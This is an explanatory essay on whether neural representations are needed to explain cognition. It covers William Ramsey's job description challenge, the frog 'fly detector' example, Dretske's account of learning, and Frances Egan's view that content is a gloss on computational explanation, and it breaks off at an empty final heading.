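# Are neural representations needed to explain cognition? William Ramsey's challenge and the replies

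## What is a neural representation, and what would it be for its content to explain anything?

A neural representation is a brain state that stands for something else, such as a face, a place or a movement. Neuroscientists often use the idea. Some cells in the hippocampus fire when an animal is at a particular spot, and researchers say these cells represent the spot. Neurons in the fusiform face area, a region of the visual system, respond selectively to faces, and researchers say they represent faces. Richmond gives both examples in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* as typical of how the field explains navigation and face recognition.

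Everyone in this dispute accepts that these cells fire and that their firing matters for behaviour. They disagree over the word "represents". The philosopher William Ramsey argues that in many such explanations the word adds nothing, because a plain account of causes and effects would explain as much. The philosopher Frances Egan argues that talk of what brain states mean is a gloss, which helps people understand a theory but is not part of it. Others hold that neuroscience cannot do without such talk.

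### The frog and the fly

Philosophers have debated many of these questions using one example, a frog that snaps at flies. The example goes back to *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), in which Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve while using magnets to move objects around the inside of a grey metal hemisphere. One group of fibres did not respond to changes in the general lighting or to the straight edge of a large dark object. They fired well when a small dark object entered their patch of the visual field, and better still when it moved in jerks.

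The neatest demonstration used a colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view. When the experimenters waved the photograph in front of the eye, such a fibre did not fire. It fired strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the picture, but not when they fixed the object to the picture and moved the two together. The experimenters said they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

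The frogs in the experiment lay stretched on a cork platform under a moist cloth, a posture in which a frog keeps still, so the recordings show what activates the fibres but not how the fibres affect behaviour. Better evidence on that comes from toads, which catch prey in much the same way. Egan (2022) summarises it in *The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science*, following the philosopher Karen Neander. The toad's optic nerve cells do not respond in a pattern that matches its behaviour, and further processing takes place in the optic tectum, a part of the midbrain. There, cells labelled T5-2 respond to worm-like shapes moving lengthwise, and their activity directly makes the toad turn towards the target. The "fly detector" of the philosophical literature is therefore a composite that responds to the same stimuli as the frog's fibres and controls behaviour as the toad's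 T5-2 cells do, a simplification that does little harm as long as one remembers it.

A representation's *vehicle* is the physical state that does the representing, which in the detector is the firing of the cell. Its *content* is what the firing is about, for example that there is a fly at a certain place, and this determines when the firing is accurate. Egan adds, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, that whatever a representation causes, it causes in virtue of its vehicle. The firing moves the tongue, and its content is not an additional cause. Much of the later argument depends on this point.

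*Covariation* is the regular connection between the cell's firing and whatever causes it. The *consumer* is the later process that uses the firing, here the motor machinery that aims and shoots the tongue. *Misrepresentation* occurs, as the example is usually told, when someone rolls a lead pellet past the frog and the cell fires and the tongue shoots out at the pellet instead of a fly.

According to Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), typical experiments in systems neuroscience correlate neural activity with a stimulus or a behaviour, and researchers commonly take the result to reveal a representation. Baker and colleagues draw four criteria for representation from the philosophical literature. Correlation is only one of them, and another is that the state has some causal effect on behaviour. Meeting both of these criteria still does not settle what the cell represents. If it represents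 whatever makes it fire, and pellets make it fire, then its content is "fly or pellet", and firing at a pellet is not a mistake. The same reasoning rules out every other error. Felipe De Brigard and Sarah Robins raise this objection in *Locating representations in the brain*. They also object that properties that always occur together, such as having a heart and having a kidney, covary with exactly the same brain states, although a thought about hearts is not a thought about kidneys.

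### Three questions about one cell

People who ask whether the frog's cell "really" represents flies may be asking any of three questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

The status question is whether the cell's firing is a representation at all. Many things covary with some things and cause others without representing anything, so we need to know what more a brain state must do to count as a representation. Ramsey's best-known challenge is about this question.

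The content question is why the firing means one thing and not another, assuming that it is a representation at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) separates this from the status question and says the debate has tended to focus on content. In *Untangling two questions about mental representation*, Ramsey (2016) complains that researchers and philosophers either conflate the two questions or ignore the one about status.

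Suppose that the cell is a representation and that its content is "fly". The explanatory question is whether saying so explains the snap any better. Richmond thinks that philosophers should start with what the notion of representation lets scientists do, and that they can make progress without first defining representation.

The longest dispute has been over what content a representation has, as in the case of the cell whose firing prompts a frog to snap. Ruth Millikan holds that the cell represents frog food, because the snapping machinery survived by feeding the frog's ancestors, and it fed them when the cell's firing coincided with food. Neander prefers something close to "small dark moving thing", since that is what the cells respond to. Peter Schulte, in *How Frogs See the World*, proposes choosing the content that fits the best scientific explanation of the animal's behaviour, and concludes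 that it includes "small, dark and moving" but not "food". Egan doubts that there is one right answer, since a biologist explaining the frog's place in its environment will say "fly", and one explaining how its visual system works will say "small dark moving thing". Withrington (2024) continues the dispute in *Frogs recognize prey*, defending yet another account that ties content to biological function.

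The candidates disagree about which snaps are mistakes.

| In front of the frog | What the frog does | Content "fly" | Content "frog food" | Content "small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fly on the move | Snaps | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A dark scrap of meat on a moving thread | Snaps | Error | Correct | Correct |
| A rolling pellet | Snaps | Error | Error | Correct |
| A fly that keeps still | Nothing | A miss | A miss | Nothing there to detect |

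They agree about what the frog does. The second column stays the same whichever content one picks, which raises the suspicion that the content explains nothing.

### The deletion test

A part of an explanation is *explanatorily idle* if one can delete it and lose nothing. To test whether content is idle, we can replace it with the causal facts and see what the explanation loses. Suppose the original explanation is that a frog snapped because a cell in its brain represented a fly. The replacement is that small dark moving things fire the cell, and the cell triggers a snap. The loss could be a fact that only the original explanation accounted for, a prediction, or a generalisation that held across many cases.

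The causal version predicts the frog's behaviour at least as well. Lettvin and colleagues observed that a frog will starve surrounded by food that does not move, and that any small moving object can fool it. Someone who knew only that the cell represents flies might wrongly expect the frog to snap at a motionless fly and ignore moving pellets. Changing the content to "small dark moving thing" corrects the prediction, but that content merely repeats the list of things that fire the cell. Egan similarly concludes that to say the toad's T5-2 cells represent a moving worm-like stimulus is "just a convenient way of describing their response profiles", and that a scientist could describe the toad's recognition of prey entirely in causal terms.

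So it seems that content adds nothing to the cell's responses if it matches them, and predicts worse if it doesn't. This would settle the question, at least for frogs, if there were nothing else to consider, but several other considerations leave it open.

One thing the causal version leaves out is error. A lead pellet fires the cell and ends up in the frog's mouth, but the causal version doesn't describe this as a mistake. Egan grants that content supports talk of misrepresentation here but denies that a scientist explaining how the toad detects prey needs it. The omission matters only if the frog's being wrong explains something further, and in this simple case it is hard to see what that would be. Error would more plausibly explain something in an animal that noticed its mistakes and corrected them.

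Content is harder to dismiss when we explain why the frog's behavior succeeds. The two causal facts don't explain why snapping at small dark moving things keeps frogs alive. We also need to know that such things are often edible insects where frogs live, and perhaps that ancestral frogs with this wiring ate better than those without it. These additions don't mention content, so the critic may count them as part of the causal story. Millikan's followers can reply that these facts are the content, so the critic still relies on it without using the word. On their theory, for the cell to mean "frog food" is just for the snapping machinery to have a history of succeeding when the cell fired in the presence of food.

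This reply seems right as far as it goes, but it exposes a limit of the test, because we can't tell whether content is gone until we have said what content is. Egan answers that the history comes in too late to help. Researchers must map what fires the cell and what the cell does before they can work out its biological function, and by then they have explained how the toad recognises prey. Her argument is persuasive if the thing to explain is how the mechanism works, but less so if it is why frogs have such a mechanism or why it succeeds in getting them food.

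The replacement sentence says that small dark *things* fire the cell, but the light they reflect and the pattern on the retina fire it too. Mazviita Chirimuuta argues in *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) that without talk of representing external objects, neuroscientists would lack "a convenient way to legitimate their exclusive focus on distal causes", meaning the objects out in the world rather than the intermediate steps. If so, the supposedly content-free sentence keeps one of the benefits of content. The critic can reply that, in the original recordings, the fibres responded in much the same way when the experimenters dimmed the light about three-hundredfold. The object predicts the firing better than the amount of light does, which is a causal reason for mentioning the object.

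One generalisation covers both animals: frogs and toads each have cells that detect prey. The shapes that fire these cells differ somewhat between the two, so a purely causal description would give two lists. To say what the lists have in common, one would probably mention that each describes what the animal's prey usually looks like. This brings back biological function, and with it the argument about whether function is content under another name.

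### Why psychologists put representations in the head

Doubts about inner meaning are older than this debate. For several decades of the twentieth century, the dominant school in American psychology was behaviourism, which tried to explain what animals do by their surroundings and their history of reward. B. F. Skinner, its most influential figure, did not deny that inner states exist. He objected in 1953 that "they are not relevant in a functional analysis" (*Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 3*, extracts from the B. F. Skinner Foundation). Knowing that thirst makes an animal drink, he argued, helps us get it to drink only if we also know how to make it thirsty. Once we know that, we can relate whatever makes the animal thirsty directly to its drinking, without mentioning thirst.

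The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* sets out the general form of the argument as a chain from the environment, through a state inside the animal, to behaviour. If the environment fixes the inner state by law, and the inner state fixes the behaviour by law, then a law connects the environment to the behaviour. Knowing about the inner state may help us understand that law but cannot change it. Skinner also complained that inner causes are hard to observe, so psychologists can invent them "without fear of contradiction", and the invented causes have "just the properties needed to account for the behavior".

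This is also a deletion test, but Skinner would delete the whole inner state from the explanation of the snap, including its vehicle. Ramsey and Egan keep the vehicle and ask only whether the explanation needs its content.

Skinner's programme declined largely because behaviour did not follow from the environment and past rewards as it required. A person who has long been rewarded for eating ice cream will not reach for a bowl of it if they don't recognise it as ice cream. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in 1959 that children learn to understand and produce sentences they have never heard, far faster than any schedule of reward could teach them. Edward Tolman had already proposed, after studying rats in mazes, that the rats carry a "cognitive map" of the maze. Cognitive psychologists concluded that the same surroundings can lead to different actions depending on how the animal represents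 them, so they brought back inner representations as *posits*, things taken to exist because assuming them helps explain the evidence. In *The Evidence for Representations*, Aizawa defends this kind of inference as ordinary scientific practice.

The argument from flexible behaviour is strong against Skinner because it shows that something complicated goes on between stimulus and response, and that we cannot predict the response without knowing about it. The argument needs another step to work against Ramsey and Egan, since a critic of content can accept all of this and still ask why the complicated inner states have to mean anything. The frog's snap is not much help as an example here, because it is among the least flexible kinds of behaviour.

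### Four positions

*Realism about representation* is the view that brain states have content independently of how anyone interprets them. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* quotes Ramsey's wording, that content is not "simply derived from our own interpretive activities". *Deflationism*, Egan's position, is the view that the vehicles are real parts of the brain but the choice of content depends partly on what the scientist wants to explain. *Fictionalism* is the view that neural representations are a useful fiction, which scientists may keep using without believing that any brain state literally has content. *Eliminativism* is the view that brain states have no content and that science should stop saying they do.

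Fictionalism seems to let researchers keep the convenience of talking about neural representations without claiming that they exist. Mark Sprevak, who developed the position in *Fictionalism about Neural Representations* (2013), objects that fictional representations cannot play the explanatory role that cognitive science needs from them. His objection has force only if content has such a role, which the deletion test is meant to determine.

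A failed test would remove the realist's usual reason for believing in the content, which is that good explanations need it. Realism could still be true, since a cell could have a content that explains nothing.

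## What must a brain state do to earn the name "representation"?

In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) examines which theories of the mind need representations to explain anything. He argues that older theories, which treat thinking as the manipulation of symbols, mostly do, but that newer ones in neuroscience and neural-network modelling mostly don't, although the people who build them talk about representations just as much.

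In the book's opening chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, Ramsey asks the reader to imagine a theory that explains some mental ability without representations. The theory would have to describe inner machinery with parts that go into particular states when particular inputs arrive. But many researchers hold that an inner state represents whatever input it responds to, so the theory would turn out to be about representations after all. He takes this as a sign that something has gone badly wrong. Evidence should be able to settle either way whether the mind works by representing things, and it could never show that the mind doesn't if every mechanism counts as representational.

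### The job description challenge

Ramsey thinks "representation" names a job, as "pump" does. If a biologist calls a structure in the body a pump but it only absorbs a chemical compound, the structure is a sponge, because a pump has to move something from one place to another. In his *job description challenge*, Ramsey demands that anyone who posits a representation show how the state functions as one inside the system.

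Ramsey uses a compass to distinguish what makes a state serve as a representation from what gives it its content, two questions that are easy to confuse. The needle has its content because its position depends on magnetic north, but it serves as a representation because a hiker uses it to find out which way to walk. Someone could fully understand the magnetism without knowing what the compass is for. The stock examples in this debate, like the compass, indicate how things are, and Ward (2026) points out that philosophers have hardly asked how states that function as commands serve as representations.

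The compass also shows why the challenge is hard. A theory of the mind can't put a hiker inside the head, because reading a compass is the sort of ability the theory should explain. So the theorist has to describe something that uses a state as a representation without being a little person with a mind.

Ramsey thinks definitions of representation have not helped much. Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, proposed that X designates Y, relative to some process, if the process takes X as input and its behaviour then depends on Y. Ramsey objects that his digestion sometimes takes a beer as input and what it does next depends on what he had for lunch, so by this definition the beer designates his lunch. He therefore gives up on defining representation and proposes looking closely at what a state does, then asking whether people would ordinarily recognise that as representing. He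 admits that this requires a judgement call.

He does set limits on the judgement. An adequate account of a representation has to meet conditions that come to roughly five:

- What the state does is recognisable, in ordinary terms, as standing for something or informing something.
- The state's having content is relevant to what it does in the system.
- The account explains all this in physical or computational terms, without an inner reader.
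- The state can misrepresent.
- The account doesn't make representations turn up almost everywhere.

Theorists tend to meet some of these requirements at the expense of others. On one reading of Ruth Millikan's theory, a state is a representation because a consumer treats it as a sign of something. Ramsey objects that this leaves the "treating" unexplained when the consumer is another part of the brain, though he allows that a different reading of Millikan does better. Fred Dretske explains everything in physical terms, but Ramsey argues that what he ends up explaining is no longer representation.

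The challenge also makes the deletion test more precise, by focusing it on whether a state's role as a representation explains something. Critics can't settle this just by describing a brain without mentioning content, because in principle we can describe anything in the language of physics, including a brain full of genuine representations. Describing the brain in terms of content doesn't settle it for realists either, because we can also say that a rock believes it ought to sit still. In a 1997 paper, Ramsey himself asked only whether the inner states of neural networks had any explanatory role. He later called that a mistake, since a state can contribute a great deal without doing so *as* a representation.

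### Four notions, two of which pass

Ramsey finds four main notions of representation in use, which differ in what is supposed to make something a representation. He accepts two, and finds both mainly in the *classical computational theory of cognition*, which treats the mind as a computer that manipulates symbols.

One is the *input-output* notion. Suppose a system multiplies by adding repeatedly. Each addition takes numbers in and gives a number out, so the inner states that pass from one addition to the next must stand for numbers. Otherwise the inner steps wouldn't be additions, and we wouldn't have explained the multiplication. Ramsey thinks this style of explanation needs the states to stand for numbers, though one might still wonder whether they do so only for the person who wants the answer.

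The other notion he accepts is *structural representation*, in which a state stands in for something by sharing its structure, as a map does. In his last chapter he compares it with the receptor notion, using two imaginary cars that must get round an S-shaped bend. One car has rods at its sides, and when the track wall pushes a rod inwards, the steering wheel turns the opposite way. The other has a groove in the shape of the bend. A rudder moves along the groove as the car advances, and the front wheels point the same way as the rudder. Ramsey thinks the second car uses its groove as a stand-in for the track, whereas the rods merely steer the first car when something presses on them. Whether structural representations really qualify as representations is a separate dispute, and Morgan argues that we need a richer conception of mental representation than either notion provides.

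According to Ramsey, the *tacit* notion of representation fails. It is common among connectionists, who model the mind with networks of simple units. They say that the strengths of the connections between units together encode what a network has learned, although no single connection stands for any single fact. Ramsey replies that this confuses representing with having a disposition. A network's structure makes it respond in certain ways, but so does the structure of anything else. For example, a bicycle's geometry helps it stay upright at speed, but nobody says that the frame encodes knowledge of balance.

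### Receptors and relays

Ramsey's main target is the *receptor*, a state that people say represents something because that thing regularly causes it. In the chapter *The receptor notion and its problems* (2007), he observes that neuroscientists often call such states "detectors" and argues that the notion is not a useful posit. Mikio Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* lists Ramsey's examples, which include the frog's fly detector, cells that respond to edges in V1 (the first visual area of the cortex), and the mechanism that shuts a Venus flytrap.

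Each edge cell fires in response to an edge at a particular angle, and its firing affects other cells further along. If that is the whole case for saying that the cell represents the edge, we can drop the claim about representation and still describe every step from the edge to the later cells. The cell is then what Ramsey calls a relay or a *causal mediator*, a state that passes an effect along and need not mean anything.

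Relays are common outside the brain. Thermostats and the immune system contain them, fire regularly causes smoke, and water and oxygen cause iron to rust. If regular causation were enough for representation, smoke would represent fire and rust would represent damp air. Anyone who rejects that result has to say what the edge cell does that rust doesn't, and the receptor notion identifies no such difference. Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, describes the complaint as being that the cell's regular dependence on the edge is the whole explanation, and content adds nothing to it.

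Ramsey accepts that the cells respond to edges and that seeing depends on them. As Sprevak notes, he also doesn't deny that regular causation might fix *what* a state represents, once something else has made it a representation. His argument differs from the objection that a frog's cell would have to represent "fly or pellet", because on his view even a receptor that responded only to flies would be a relay.

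### Dretske's defence

Dretske agreed that having a regular cause is not enough to make a brain state a representation, and in 1988 he proposed a further condition. Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, explains it with an example about cows, roughly as follows.

A cell in a farmhand's brain might fire at cows and occasionally at horses. Dretske says that its firing, *v*, carries the information that *i* when P(*i* | *v*) = 1, meaning that the firing guarantees *i*, given the laws of nature and suitable conditions. The firing therefore carries only the information that a cow, a horse, or something else that sets the cell off is present. Information in this sense is never false, but a representation must be able to be false, so carrying information isn't enough to make a state a representation.

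Through learning, the cell acquires the job of indicating cows in particular. When the cell fires, the farmhand sometimes fetches a milking stool. He is rewarded if the animal is a cow but not if it is a horse, and the reward strengthens the link between the cell and fetching the stool. After enough of this, the cell represents cows, even though P(cow | *v*) is still less than 1, and it misrepresents when it fires at a horse.

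Dretske thought that this also lets content explain behaviour. He accepted that the cell's physical firing sends the farmhand across the barn today, and he called this the *triggering cause*. But the cell is wired to fetching a stool rather than a saddle because it fired at cows, and fetching stools for cows had good results. Dretske called this a *structuring cause*, which explains why a chain of causes is arranged as it is. The content has no additional effect at the moment of action, but he thought we need it to understand why the farmhand has this wiring.

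Ramsey says Dretske asks exactly the right questions, but he rejects Dretske's answer. A gun's firing pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, and gunsmiths put it there because it reliably does so. It therefore meets both of Dretske's conditions as Sprevak states them. It depends on the trigger in the right way, and it is in the gun because of that dependence. Yet nobody thinks the pin represents the trigger, and we can explain how guns work and why they have firing pins without saying that it does.

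Another of Ramsey's examples is a tree that someone plants in a yard for shade. The tree is there because the planter relies on a regular connection between trees and shade. But Ramsey, quoted by Rupert, says "it doesn't tell me anything". So we can use something because it is regularly connected with something else, without using it as a source of information. This undermines a principle that Akagi identifies as Ramsey's target, that whatever we build into a system because it carries information must have the job of carrying information. Ramsey also denies that having a job is enough to make error possible, since a heart that beats irregularly malfunctions without being mistaken about anything.

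These examples raise a problem for a reply that looked promising for the frog, that the history of success *is* the content, so citing the history is citing the content. The firing pin has the same general kind of history, so if such a history were enough for content, the pin would have content too.

Dretske's defenders can answer that a gunsmith's choice is not learning, and Rupert complains that Ramsey pays too little attention to learning's role in the theory. But it is hard to see why learning should turn a relay into a representation. If someone developed guns by trial and error, keeping whichever parts made them fire most reliably, the process would be fairly close to learning by reward, and the firing pin still wouldn't represent anything. A defender could insist that the learning has to take place within an animal's own lifetime, but would then have to explain why that matters. Dretske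 seems right that an explanation of the farmhand's wiring must mention cows, and not only events inside the head. The dispute is over whether mentioning cows in that explanation amounts to mentioning content.

### An unnoticed change of subject

If receptors and tacit knowledge are not representations, then much of cognitive science has been gradually moving away from representation without anyone noticing. Ramsey began to suspect this in the mid-1980s as a graduate student at the University of California, San Diego, where connectionism was taking off. He kept asking how the nodes in these networks functioned as representations. People often shrugged and asked what else the nodes could be doing.

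Ramsey compares representation to the solid spheres in Ptolemy's astronomy, which kept the stars in formation as they circled the Earth. Once Copernicus proposed that the Earth was turning instead, the stars no longer needed anything to hold them, but he kept the spheres, and people didn't give them up until Descartes. Ramsey thinks representation is a similar leftover, which had an explanatory role in classical theories but has none in many of their successors. He concedes that the comparison is imperfect, since astronomers knew what the spheres were for, whereas cognitive scientists have never agreed on what representations are for.

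One consequence would be that some current theories are closer to behaviourism than their proponents suppose. Clark Hull, a behaviourist more willing than Skinner to explain behaviour by inner states, placed intermediate states between stimulus and response. Ramsey thinks these often did much the same job as what researchers now call representations. If the brain turned out to contain no representations, it would also seem to follow that nobody believes or wants anything, since beliefs and desires are representations if anything is.

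Ramsey doesn't assert that conclusion. Gualtiero Piccinini's review, *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation*, interpreted him as endorsing connectionism and therefore the elimination of beliefs. Ramsey replied online that he endorsed no particular theory and that there was not yet enough evidence to settle the matter. He claimed only that *if* connectionist models of the kind he discussed are right, there are no beliefs. He added that some readers might prefer to start from the premise that beliefs exist and reject the models.

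The claim about drift is the weakest part of the book. Piccinini objects that connectionists can appeal to inner models and input-output representations just as classical theorists do. Sprevak makes a similar objection about neuroscience, where researchers often explain an animal's success by saying that it draws conclusions from an inner model of its surroundings. They treat a cell that responds to edges as part of such a model, with its activity standing in for the edge in later processing. Such a receptor would do more than relay a signal.

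If Ramsey meant to separate classical theories from neuroscience, the objection shows that he drew the line in the wrong place. It doesn't show that any particular receptor is a representation. To show that a cell's activity stands in for an edge, researchers need evidence about how later processes use that activity, which a list of what makes the cell fire doesn't provide.

### Ramsey after 2007

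Ramsey said in the same online discussion that he was trying to defend the idea of representation from a "creeping deflationism" that would make nearly everything a representational system, though many people read the book as an attack on representation. His later papers support his description of his aim.

In *Must Cognition Be Representational?*, Ramsey (2015) argues against defining cognition as whatever involves representations. He says such a definition needlessly restricts what theorists may propose and turns an empirical claim about the mind into a matter of definition. It also encourages people to find a representation in every cognitive process, and so to settle for notions of representation that he calls "explanatorily vacuous".

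Ramsey's 2016 paper separates a state's status as a representation from its content, and suggests that some theories philosophers treat as rivals are complementary. One theory might explain how a map in a rat's hippocampus does the job of a map, and another might explain why it is a map of one maze rather than another. This suggestion is close to what Sprevak had asked for in his review. The example also softens the contrast Ramsey drew in 2007, since the hippocampal map comes from neuroscience.

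In his later chapter *Defending Representation Realism*, Ramsey (2021) argues against deflationists, who want to keep representations but set weaker requirements for them. As he describes them, they deny that a representational theory's explanatory value depends on real structures in the brain that play a representational role. He considers three versions of the view and argues that in each case the deflationist either misdescribes what scientists do or ends up as an ordinary realist or an ordinary eliminativist. Ramsey is therefore stricter than most neuroscientists about which states count as representations, and more of a realist than Egan about the states that do.

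### Attempts to save the receptor

Rupert objects that Ramsey's reasoning would rule out far too much. Electrostatic forces act everywhere in nature and also help govern how DNA bonds, yet "nucleic acid" is still a legitimate scientific category. In the same way, he argues, representations in the brain can be made from regular causation even though regular causation is found everywhere.

On Rupert's account, a receptor becomes a mental representation by meeting three conditions. It must belong to a system whose parts together explain intelligent behaviour. It must help to direct behaviour towards the thing it responds to. And its role must depend on kinds of processing distinctive of cognition, such as adjusting connections in a network to reduce errors. Suppose that a unit in someone's brain responds to an acquaintance called John, and helps to produce remarks like "Hi, John" and actions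 like handing over things John has asked to borrow. Rupert thinks the unit represents John. If the person says "Hi, John" to a stranger called Tom, we can explain this as misrepresentation. Taking the unit to represent John will also predict the person's behaviour in new situations better than taking it to represent "John or Tom".

The point about DNA is a good reply to anyone who thinks that common ingredients disqualify a category. But Rupert reports that Ramsey has a different worry, that receptors do the same thing in brains as in thermostats, which is to pass effects along. Rupert's conditions about the surrounding system don't fully meet this worry, because a relay in a clever system may still be a relay. The condition about directing behaviour is more promising, but a thermostat also responds to the warmth of a room and acts on it.

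In Tom's case, a critic can say that the unit responds to a certain kind of face, which both men have. This description predicts the mistaken greeting without treating it as a mistake, much as "small dark moving thing" did for the frog. Rupert argues only that nothing in principle prevents receptors from being mental representations, and leaves open whether the brain contains any.

Akagi asks why, if neuroscientists really use the receptor notion, none of them says that a gun's firing pin represents its trigger. He answers that they apply the notion only to systems they view as organisms. Viewing something as an organism, in his sense, means attributing goals to it and believing that mechanisms inside it produce behaviour that serves those goals. A receptor counts as a representation if it belongs to one of those mechanisms. Frogs easily qualify as organisms in this sense, but guns don't.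 Herbert, a robot that wandered around a laboratory at MIT collecting soda cans, is a borderline case, since people differ in how willing they are to say that it had goals.

According to Akagi, scientists say that brain cells represent something to mark which of the cells' activities matters to the animal. Cells in V1 consume glucose and also pick out boundaries in the animal's surroundings, and saying that they represent edges singles out the second activity. This is probably a fair description of how neuroscientists use the word. But it makes the difference between a receptor and a firing pin depend on what surrounds them, even though both could be doing the same job. We could also say that the cells have the function of responding to edges, without calling them representations. Akagi accepts that he is describing when scientists call something a representation and has not explained what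 makes it one.

Neuroscientists may just mean something weaker by "representation". Eric Thomson, who works in the field, makes this objection in the discussion of Piccinini's review. He says neuroscientists use the word to mean, roughly, indicating something, and that Ramsey should say this notion lacks certain features that interest Ramsey rather than that it isn't genuine. Thomson also accepts calling a representation a causal mediator, because what matters is the kind of mediating it does.

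Ramsey had already answered a version of this objection. The psychologist H. L. Roitblat defined a representation as any internal change that experience causes, and concluded that it was pointless to argue over whether representations exist. Ramsey imagines someone who claims to have a representational theory of disease but uses "representation" to mean viruses and bacteria. The viruses and bacteria do explain the illnesses, but calling them representations doesn't make the theory representational. Ramsey also thinks that people who posit representations usually suppose they can explain some failures of behaviour as the result of an animal getting the world wrong, and that a weaker notion of representation doesn't entitle them to do so.

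This answer works only against those who draw the further conclusions. A neuroscientist who uses "represents edges" to mean "responds selectively to edges and affects what happens next", and infers nothing more from it, has at most chosen a misleading word. Ramsey could not object to the science, since he allows that the theories he criticises may be true once they are described properly. Philosophical argument can't settle how many neuroscientists are this careful, which is a question about their practice.

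Klein and Clutton, in *What Is the Job of the Job Description Challenge?*, doubt that Ramsey's challenge has a single answer. They distinguish a representation's relation to the world (esoteric semantics) from its meaning within a computational framework (exoteric semantics). They find three ways to look to cognitive science for an answer to the challenge. Two of them yield an answer, but an uninteresting one, and they think recent writers have mostly read the challenge in these ways. On the reading they prefer, the challenge is about how the two kinds of meaning interact. It then has to be answered case by case, and Klein and Clutton think cognitive scientists have already done so in some cases.

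## Is content only a gloss on a computational explanation?

Ramsey would not call a state a representation if its content plays no role in the system. Egan thinks that content about things like faces and flies never plays such a role in computational theories of the brain, but she would let researchers keep the word. On her account, the states are real, and researchers have good reasons to describe them as about faces or flies. She denies only that these descriptions are part of the explanation of the animal's abilities.

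### The adding machine

Egan developed this view over several papers and sets it out most fully in her book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). She starts from an account of what it is for a physical system to compute, and her standard example is an adding machine. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, she says that a system adds if we can match its physical states with numbers so that going into the state for *n*, and then the state for *m*, causes it to go into the state for *n* + *m*.

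The matching takes two steps. The first, which Egan calls the *realization function*, sorts physical states into computational ones. In an electronic adder, slightly different voltages might all count as the same computational state because they have the same effects. After this step we know that two states, s1 and s2, together cause a third, s3. The second step, the *interpretation function*, assigns contents to the computational states. If s1 stands for 2, s2 for 3 and s3 for 5, and the machine's other states fit the same pattern, we can see that it is adding.

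Egan calls these numbers the machine's *mathematical content* and counts them as part of the explanation. She thinks we can leave out what the numbers count. Suppose a farmer connects the adder to two gates to count the sheep entering a field. We might say that s1 stands for two sheep. If a shopkeeper connects the machine to two tills instead, s1 stands for two pounds. The machine works the same way in both places, and addition explains how it gets from its inputs to its output. To explain why the farmer gets the right total, we have to add that each sheep passing through a gate raises that gate's count by one. But this is a causal fact, and we can state it without saying that anything in the machine means "sheep".

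Egan calls this other sort of content, about sheep or edges or faces, *cognitive content*. This is the content she says is a gloss.

### Seeing edges and reaching for things

Egan applies the same analysis to David Marr's theory of vision, in which an early stage of processing works as a filter. It takes in the intensity of light at each point of the retinal image and computes ∇²(G ∗ I), where I is the image, G blurs it slightly to remove noise, and ∇² (the Laplacian) measures how the gradient of brightness changes from place to place. The output passes through zero where brightness changes most sharply, often along the edges of objects.

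Egan argues that the filter would compute this function anywhere, even as part of an ear. But it helps an animal see only if sharp changes in brightness tend to mark something important in the scene, such as the boundary of an object. So the theory has to include that fact about our surroundings as well as the mathematics.

Her other main example is Shadmehr and Wise's (2005) model of reaching. The brain works out the positions of the target and the hand in eye-centred coordinates, and subtracts the hand's position from the target's: X(difference) = X(target) − X(hand). It then converts the difference into changes in joint angles. A sailor who knew the distance and direction of both the ship and a buried treasure from the home port could plot a course to the treasure by the same subtraction. We already understand vector subtraction, so learning that the motor system does it tells us something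 about how reaching works.

Egan calls the explanatory part of a theory the *theory proper*. It includes the mathematical function, the algorithms and structures that compute it, and an *ecological component*, the facts about the normal environment, such as which things regularly occur with which internal states. The claim that the filter's output represents edges is a gloss on the theory proper.

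The gloss is useful for several reasons. We start out wanting to know how animals see what is around them, and a formula with a Laplacian in it doesn't obviously answer that until we add that its output represents edges. The gloss also helps researchers follow a long series of computations, and it can stand in for a mechanism that nobody has described yet. Finally, it lets us call some outputs mistakes. If we have said that the filter's output represents edges, and it responds to a shadow in dim light, we will say that it has misrepresented the shadow as an edge, even though it has computed the same function as always.

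Egan uses a story about a textbook to illustrate how people choose a gloss. An imaginary mechanism called Visua computes depth from differences between points in the retinal images, and on Earth its states correlate with edges. On Twin Earth, where light behaves differently, creatures have an identical mechanism whose states correlate with shadows, and this helps them see what is where. A publisher wants to sell one textbook on both planets, so the author writes in a new edition that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that covers edges and shadows. Readers on Earth now need an appendix to learn how animals there see edges, and sales fall. Neither edition gets the mechanism wrong, but the first has a gloss that suits its readers better.

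### Three claims

Egan, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, sums up her account in three claims:

- We can regard a state as a representation without supposing that some special, substantive relation connects it to what it is about.
- Content is not essential to a state. The same kind of state might have had a different content, or none.
- People always ascribe content for practical reasons. It is a way of describing features of the mind that are not themselves about anything.

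The first claim doesn't mean that any interpretation is as good as any other. In the Brains Blog's *Symposium* on the book, Egan allowed that many relations, some of them causal, may connect Paris to a state of someone's brain, and that some of these give us a reason to interpret the state as about Paris. But she denied that the interpretation is a further relation between the brain and the city. We still couldn't justify saying that a system represents share prices unless its states followed the market.

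Egan also doesn't think that neural representations are fictions. Fictional things can't cause anything, but the vehicles do, and would even if nobody interpreted them. She compares the vehicles to genes, which biologists identify by their effects while ignoring some of the underlying chemistry.

### Why researchers say "face"

In *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* (2025), Johan Heemskerk, who disagrees with Egan, illustrates her view with the fusiform face area. Activity there may correlate with faces, but it may also correlate with face-like shapes, or with two dots above a curved line, which experimenters sometimes use as a stimulus. Researchers could therefore say that the activity represents two dots above a curve. On Egan's view, they say "face" because they and their readers want to know how people recognise faces, and the other description would make it hard to see how the research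 was relevant to that question.

As with the frog, the choice of content changes which responses count as mistakes but not what the neurons do. But more evidence would remove some of this apparent freedom. Researchers can check whether the area responds more strongly to photographs of faces than to dots and curves, and if it does, "two dots above a curve" is a poor description of what drives it. It is harder to think of an experiment that would decide between "face" and a full list of the visible features that faces have, since anything with all those features would look like a face. Egan's explanation is most plausible for that choice.

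### Keeping the word

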